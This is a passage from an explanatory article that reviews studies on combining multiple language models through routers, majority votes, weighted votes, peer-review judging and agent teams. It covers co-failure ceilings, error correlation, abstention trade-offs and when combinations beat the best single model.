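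The ceiling is an old idea in research on classifiers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) applied it to 67 language models from 21 providers and showed how to estimate it from a sample. On 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, all 67 models were wrong, a co-failure rate of 5.2%. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best single model solved 83.6% of the problems, so no vote or router could have gained more than 11.2 percentage points on this sample. Even at a co-failure rate of 3.0%, the limit would be 13.4 points.

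A company can do this calculation before paying for a router. If the largest possible gain wouldn't cover the extra cost, there is no point in building one. The calculation needs graded answers, although Chen at one point describes it as needing no labels.

| | MATH-500 | Competitive programming | GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 67 | 18 | 52 |
| Questions | 330 | 63 | 130 |
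| Best single model | 83.6% | 82.5% | 84.6% |
| Co-failure rate | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Ceiling | 94.8% | 92.1% | 100% |
| Largest possible gain | 11.2 points | 9.6 points | 15.4 points |

For every question in GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, at least one model was right. Guessing alone could produce this result. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them were wrong on a given question would be below one in a million. Adding a model, even one that only guesses, can never lower the ceiling on a router's accuracy. Part of the possible gain on multiple-choice questions may therefore come from lucky guesses, which no router could predict.

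To test the effect of the format, Chen removed the options from the GPQA questions and asked 18 models to write their own answers. A panel of five language models judged whether each answer matched the reference. All 18 models failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7%. This rate rose to 24.1% when an answer counted as right only if all five judges accepted it, and fell to 3.8% when one judge was enough. The size of the effect depends heavily on the grading, but no model answered some of the questions correctly under any of the three rules.

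A faulty answer key can also make every model look wrong at once. There were only 17 shared failures on MATH-500, so a few such errors would matter. To guard against this in the programming problems, Chen kept only those where the grading software accepted a solution known to be correct.

### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal co-failure

People who combine language models usually report the correlation between two models' errors, averaged over all pairs. Chen proves that this average doesn't determine the co-failure rate of three or more models. In the proof's example, each of three models is wrong on half the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, so no pair has correlated errors. Two very different groups of models fit this description. The table's last two columns follow from the others.

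| | No model wrong | Exactly one wrong | Exactly two wrong | All three wrong | Oracle | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Second group | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 75% |

As with the earlier arrangements that had the same double fault, the group in which all three models fail together has by far the more accurate vote, despite its lower ceiling. The co-failure rate therefore sets an upper limit on the vote's accuracy but doesn't predict the accuracy itself.

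With real models, the error correlation between pairs can mislead about how often a larger group will all be wrong, mainly because some questions are too hard for every model. Suppose every model gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and each fails independently on 20% of the rest. The error correlation between two models is only about 0.17, and they are both wrong on 8.8% of questions. Five models are all wrong on 5.03%. Adding more models brings the rate closer to 5% but never below it, though someone who saw only the low correlation might expect it to keep falling towards zero.

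Chen measured this gap on MATH-500 by fitting a standard statistical model in which one shared factor, roughly the difficulty of the question, explains why models fail together. When Chen set the strength of this factor from the pairwise correlations, the statistical model predicted a co-failure rate of 2.1%. The observed rate was 5.2%, about 2.5 times as high, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 3.4. Giving every pair of models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The ratio of the observed rate to the first prediction grew with the size of the group, from 1 for random pairs to 2.5 for all 67 models. An earlier version of the analysis put the ratio at 32 because it used the wrong type of correlation, a mistake Chen reports and warns others against.

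Choosing models from different providers helps only a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly by how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Chen reports that the errors were substantially correlated, and more so between accurate models and between models from the same provider. Chen also measured error correlation in a pool of 15 current models. On a mixture of four fairly easy benchmarks, it averaged 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

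Correlation also limits what a large pool can achieve. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the lowest error that an unlimited pool could reach on yes-or-no questions, using the same kind of statistical model. If all the models have accuracy p and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the best possible combiner still has an error of

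Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model fails. For models with an accuracy of 80%, the limit is about 12% at a correlation of 0.5 and about 17% at a correlation of 0.8. At the higher correlation, an unlimited number of models would remove less than a sixth of a single model's error.

Turkmen and colleagues found that, for 12 models answering medical questions, their formula closely matched how often any given number of the models failed at once. This is consistent with Chen's results, because the formula's error grows with the number of models and Chen's pool was more than five times as large.

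### How far routers and votes fall short

A high oracle score is useful only if a practical method can get near it. Chen tested whether one could, using the pool of 15 models. On the four easier benchmarks, the best single model scored 92.3% and the oracle 96.7%, so a perfect router would have gained 4.4 points. On MMLU-Pro, the best model scored 85.0% and the oracle 97.0%.

Chen tried four routers on the easier questions. In the table, 100% would mean a router matched the oracle, and a negative figure means it did worse than always using the best single model.

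| Router | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Simple classifier using the question's words and subject | 9% |
| Stronger predictor of whether each model will be right | −9% |
| Direct predictor of the best model for the question | −127% |
| GPT-5-mini, given a summary of every model's strengths | 0% |

GPT-5-mini chose the same model for every question, the one that was best overall. Chen concludes that when strong models disagree, a question's wording carries little information about which one will be right.

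That may be true, but the experiment is too small to settle it. Even a perfect router could have improved on the best model on only about 21 of the 480 questions, a gain of 4.4 points. The plausible range for the simplest router was −67% to 50% of that gain. A router trained on many thousands of questions might do better, especially if the models specialised in different subjects.

Routing can also save money without improving on the strongest model's accuracy. Chen built a cascade in which GPT-5-nano, a cheap model, answered each question five times, and Claude Opus 4.8 took over when those answers disagreed too much. On held-out questions, the cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than a random split between the two models at the same cost. The advantage almost disappeared when Chen added noise to the measure of disagreement, because the noisy measure no longer identified which questions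 to pass on.

Voting did worse than routing. Across all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models, the majority vote was on average 2 points less accurate than the group's best member on the easier questions and 10 points less on MMLU-Pro. Kim's 2026 audit of diversity measures found the same pattern with other models. In both studies, most groups had members of unequal ability, so two weaker models could often outvote a stronger one.

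### One strong model or several different ones

Taking several answers from one strong model avoids that problem, although the answers tend to share the same errors. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave the fusing model several answers from the best model, a method called Self-MoA, and compared this with giving it answers from several different models. According to Chen's summary of the results, Self-MoA often beat the mixture. Li, Lin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between quality and diversity. Mixing models adds variety but usually lowers the average quality of the answers, so it helps only if the models are about equally good.

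Chen tested that condition on MMLU-Pro with six models whose accuracies ranged from 74% to 86.5%. A mixed group combined answers from different models, and a second group combined the same number of answers from the best of the six. The errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model. With three answers in each group, the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 divisions of the samples, and the mixed group was more accurate every time, by 1 to 5 points. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

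This is the most direct evidence that different models can be worth combining, but it comes from one group of six models on one benchmark. The advantage was smaller when the answers were combined another way, and Chen describes the effect as supported in one setting but not established. The models were also only loosely matched, since the best made about half as many errors as the worst.

Both studies offer some evidence that a mixture needs members of similar ability. Their average results differ because Li, Lin and colleagues compared Self-MoA with ordinary mixtures, while Chen first removed the much weaker models.

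### Giving fewer wrong answers

The section on the 2002 result describes five-model ensembles that scored more than six points below their best member on ten benchmarks. They come from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, by Ross Tieman and Evan Markou. Tieman and Markou chose these ensembles for diversity, and the ensembles gave fewer wrong answers than other groups of equal ability.

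Tieman and Markou's measure of diversity requires no test questions. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the replies with an ordinary text compressor. If two replies share phrasing or structure, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. They shuffled each reply to estimate how much of this saving depended only on the replies' length and mix of characters, and subtracted that part. They took the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible groups of five models and compared each with groups whose members had similar accuracies.

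Under a majority rule, a group answers only if at least three of its five members agree, and otherwise abstains. The diverse groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than the matched groups (11.4 against 12.7 per 100 questions) and slightly more correct answers (72.4 against 71.6). They gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. A plausible explanation is that diverse models make different mistakes, so three of them are less likely to agree on a wrong answer.

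Stricter rules reduce the number of wrong answers much further but leave more questions unanswered. The table gives the results for the diverse groups, per 100 questions.

| Who answers | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best member alone | 84.7 | 15.3 | 0 |
| Most common answer, unless tied | 78.1 | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| At least three of five agree | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| At least four of five agree | 50.7 | 5.0 | 44.3 |
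| All five agree | 28.0 | 1.4 | 70.6 |

Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. Using the best member alone gives the highest total if c is below about 3.2. Requiring four of the five to agree is best if c is between about 3.4 and 6.3, and requiring all five is best above that. The best member alone is the better choice for a quiz, but a clinic that can pass uncertain cases to a doctor might reasonably accept many abstentions to avoid a few serious errors.

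This comparison favours the groups because the best member must always answer. Asking that model several times and abstaining when its answers disagree might work just as well and would take no more computation.

Diversity stopped helping under the stricter rules. When four of five members had to agree, the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers only because they answered fewer questions. When both kinds of group answered the same number of questions, the diverse groups were wrong 5.0 times per 100 questions and the matched groups 5.1 times.

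Agreement is also a poor guide on very hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test at the limits of expert knowledge, the diverse groups had a correct majority on 11.2% of the questions and a wrong majority on 42.7%, so about four in five of their majorities were wrong. Diversity still helped, since the matched groups had a wrong majority on 47.0%.

### Where combinations beat the best model

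Several studies report combinations that did better than every member.

Komiyama and colleagues combined language models by optimising the weights in a vote. They sampled many answers from each model and looked for weights that would make the correct answer win on as many problems as possible. For any one problem, the weights that make the correct answer win form a region with flat sides, so standard optimisation software can search for a point that lies in the largest number of regions. With unlimited votes, GPT-OSS-20B scored 90.0% and Nemotron-Nano-9B scored 73.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Together they scored 93.3%.

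A weaker model can help a stronger one. Suppose that on some problem the stronger model gives a particular wrong answer 45% of the time and the correct one 40% of the time, while the weaker model gives the correct answer 50% of the time and that wrong answer only 5% of the time. If the stronger model has a weight of 0.8 and the weaker one 0.2, the correct answer gets 42% of the votes and the wrong one 37%. The weaker model's small weight can change the result when the stronger model's answers are almost evenly split, but not when they heavily favor one answer.

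AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain from 90.0% to 93.3% is a single problem. Komiyama and colleagues also chose the weights using the same problems they scored the ensemble on. In a fairer test, they learned weights on the 2024 competition and applied them to the 2025 one. Of 165 groups of three models, 106 did at least as well as their best member and 59 did worse. Some of the 106 only matched their best member, which a weighted ensemble can do by giving nearly all the weight to that model.

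Written answers rarely match word for word, so a simple vote doesn't work for them. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, used a form of peer review instead. Four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, answered a question and then scored all four answers. Each model saw the answers three at a time and in both orders, because language models tend to favour answers in certain positions. The system returned the answer with the highest average score. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the answer was correct or, for AlpacaEval, judged better than a reference answer.

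| Test | Best single model for that test | Qwen2.5-7B | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 75.3 | 62.5 | 76.9 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 27.6 | 27.6 | 30.4 |
| Average | 65.9 | 62.7 | 67.4 |

Peer review beat the best single model on every test, though on MATH by only 0.2 points. Its advantage is larger when compared with using one model for all the tests. It scored 4.7 points higher on average than Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the best average, mainly because it could also draw on Llama-3.1-8B, which was better on factual questions. A version that estimated each judge's reliability without using correct answers raised the MATH score to 71.0.

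Averaging over several judges was important, because the MATH score was lower than Qwen2.5-7B's own when any one of the four models did all the judging. The method takes a lot of computation, since four judges each score four sets of three answers in both orders, which makes 32 scoring calls per question. The main comparison doesn't include a vote among 36 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which would need about as many calls.

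Using a language model as a judge isn't always better than taking a majority vote, either. When Komiyama and colleagues compared ways of choosing among five answers from GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, the majority vote did better. These mathematics problems have short answers that are easy to count, and a judge may be unable to tell which long solution contains a mistake.

Turkmen and colleagues improved the choice of members by starting with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adding the one whose answers add the most information about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. They prove that if the models' errors were independent, the best group would consist of the most accurate models. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions they had converted to yes-or-no form, the method chose two OpenAI models and then Qwen3-235b, passing over more accurate OpenAI models that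 made similar errors. Another rule, which avoided any overlap between answers, chose two of the weakest models early and did worse.

The best groups chosen this way had an error of 16.3% on questions not used to choose them, compared with 17.0% for the best groups made up of the most accurate models. But in the run for which Turkmen and colleagues list the selected models, GPT-5-chat alone had an error of 16.9%. Using five models this way therefore reduced the error by about 0.6 percentage points, and choosing members by accuracy alone did not reduce it. On questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the best group had an error of 14.1%, compared with 15.0% for GPT-4.1 alone.

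Larger groups did worse. With all 13 models, the error on MMLU rose to 17.1%, two points above GPT-4.1's. The combiner looks up which label was more common in the training data for each pattern of answers. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, slightly more than the number of training examples, so many patterns were rare or missing. The additional models may have provided useful information, but the combiner didn't have enough data to learn how to use it.

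Forecasting systems can average probabilities instead of voting. In the study that found Grok 4 useful to a team, Aitchison and colleagues tested all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The five models scored similarly on their own, which made it easier for those with less correlated forecasts to improve the average.

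In all four cases, the method limits the harm a weaker model can do. Komiyama and colleagues' weights reduce its influence, peer review can reject its answer, and Turkmen and colleagues' combiner learns when to ignore it. In the remaining case, the forecasters were already about equally good. None of these methods gives every available model an equal vote, as most of the losing groups did. The gains over the best single model are small, at most about three points on every test that measures accuracy. The largest of these gains come from tests where the researchers made choices using the scored questions or where a different model judged the quality of the text.

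### Discussion and teams of agents

The evidence for having models discuss their answers is mixed so far. In principle, discussion should do better than voting, because a model that sees a better argument can change its answer. Chen and colleagues' peer-review experiments included an established method in which models debate the answer. It scored 91.8% on GSM8K, against 91.5% for the best single model, but on MATH it scored 47.3%, 22 points below the best single model, Qwen2.5-7B. Eight other combination methods, including several that average probabilities token by token, also scored below Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, though most did so by a smaller margin. The debate result comes from small models and one implementation, so stronger models might debate more productively.

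A simple calculation shows why discussion helps weak models more easily than strong ones. Suppose it corrects a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. If accuracy beforehand is p, it changes by

f(1 − p) − sp,

which is positive only if p is below f/(f + s). A discussion that corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones helps if accuracy starts below 67% and does harm above that. As models improve, they have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose.

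Agents are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, often using tools such as web browsers. Agents in a team may divide a task or check each other's work, so a team does more than combine answers to one question. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such coordination helps. According to Turkmen and colleagues, the benefit shrank or became negative once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. In the formula above, a 45% threshold would mean that coordination spoils right answers at about 1.2 times the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. This interpretation is rough because agents can also fail in other ways.

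The threshold applies to the tasks and models in that study, and newer agents may coordinate better. Still, it suggests comparing a team with its best single agent, not just an average one, before adding members. Turkmen and colleagues also cite *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which identified misalignment between agents, such as working at cross-purposes, as a leading cause of failure. Voting avoids this problem because the members never have to coordinate.

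Errors can also spread through a team of agents, because one agent's output becomes another's input. In a vote, each model answers separately, so a mistake counts only once. Tieman and Markou suggest that the models' shared tendencies could build up from step to step in a team. They tested only separate answers to fixed questions, and leave open whether choosing diverse models would make a team more reliable.
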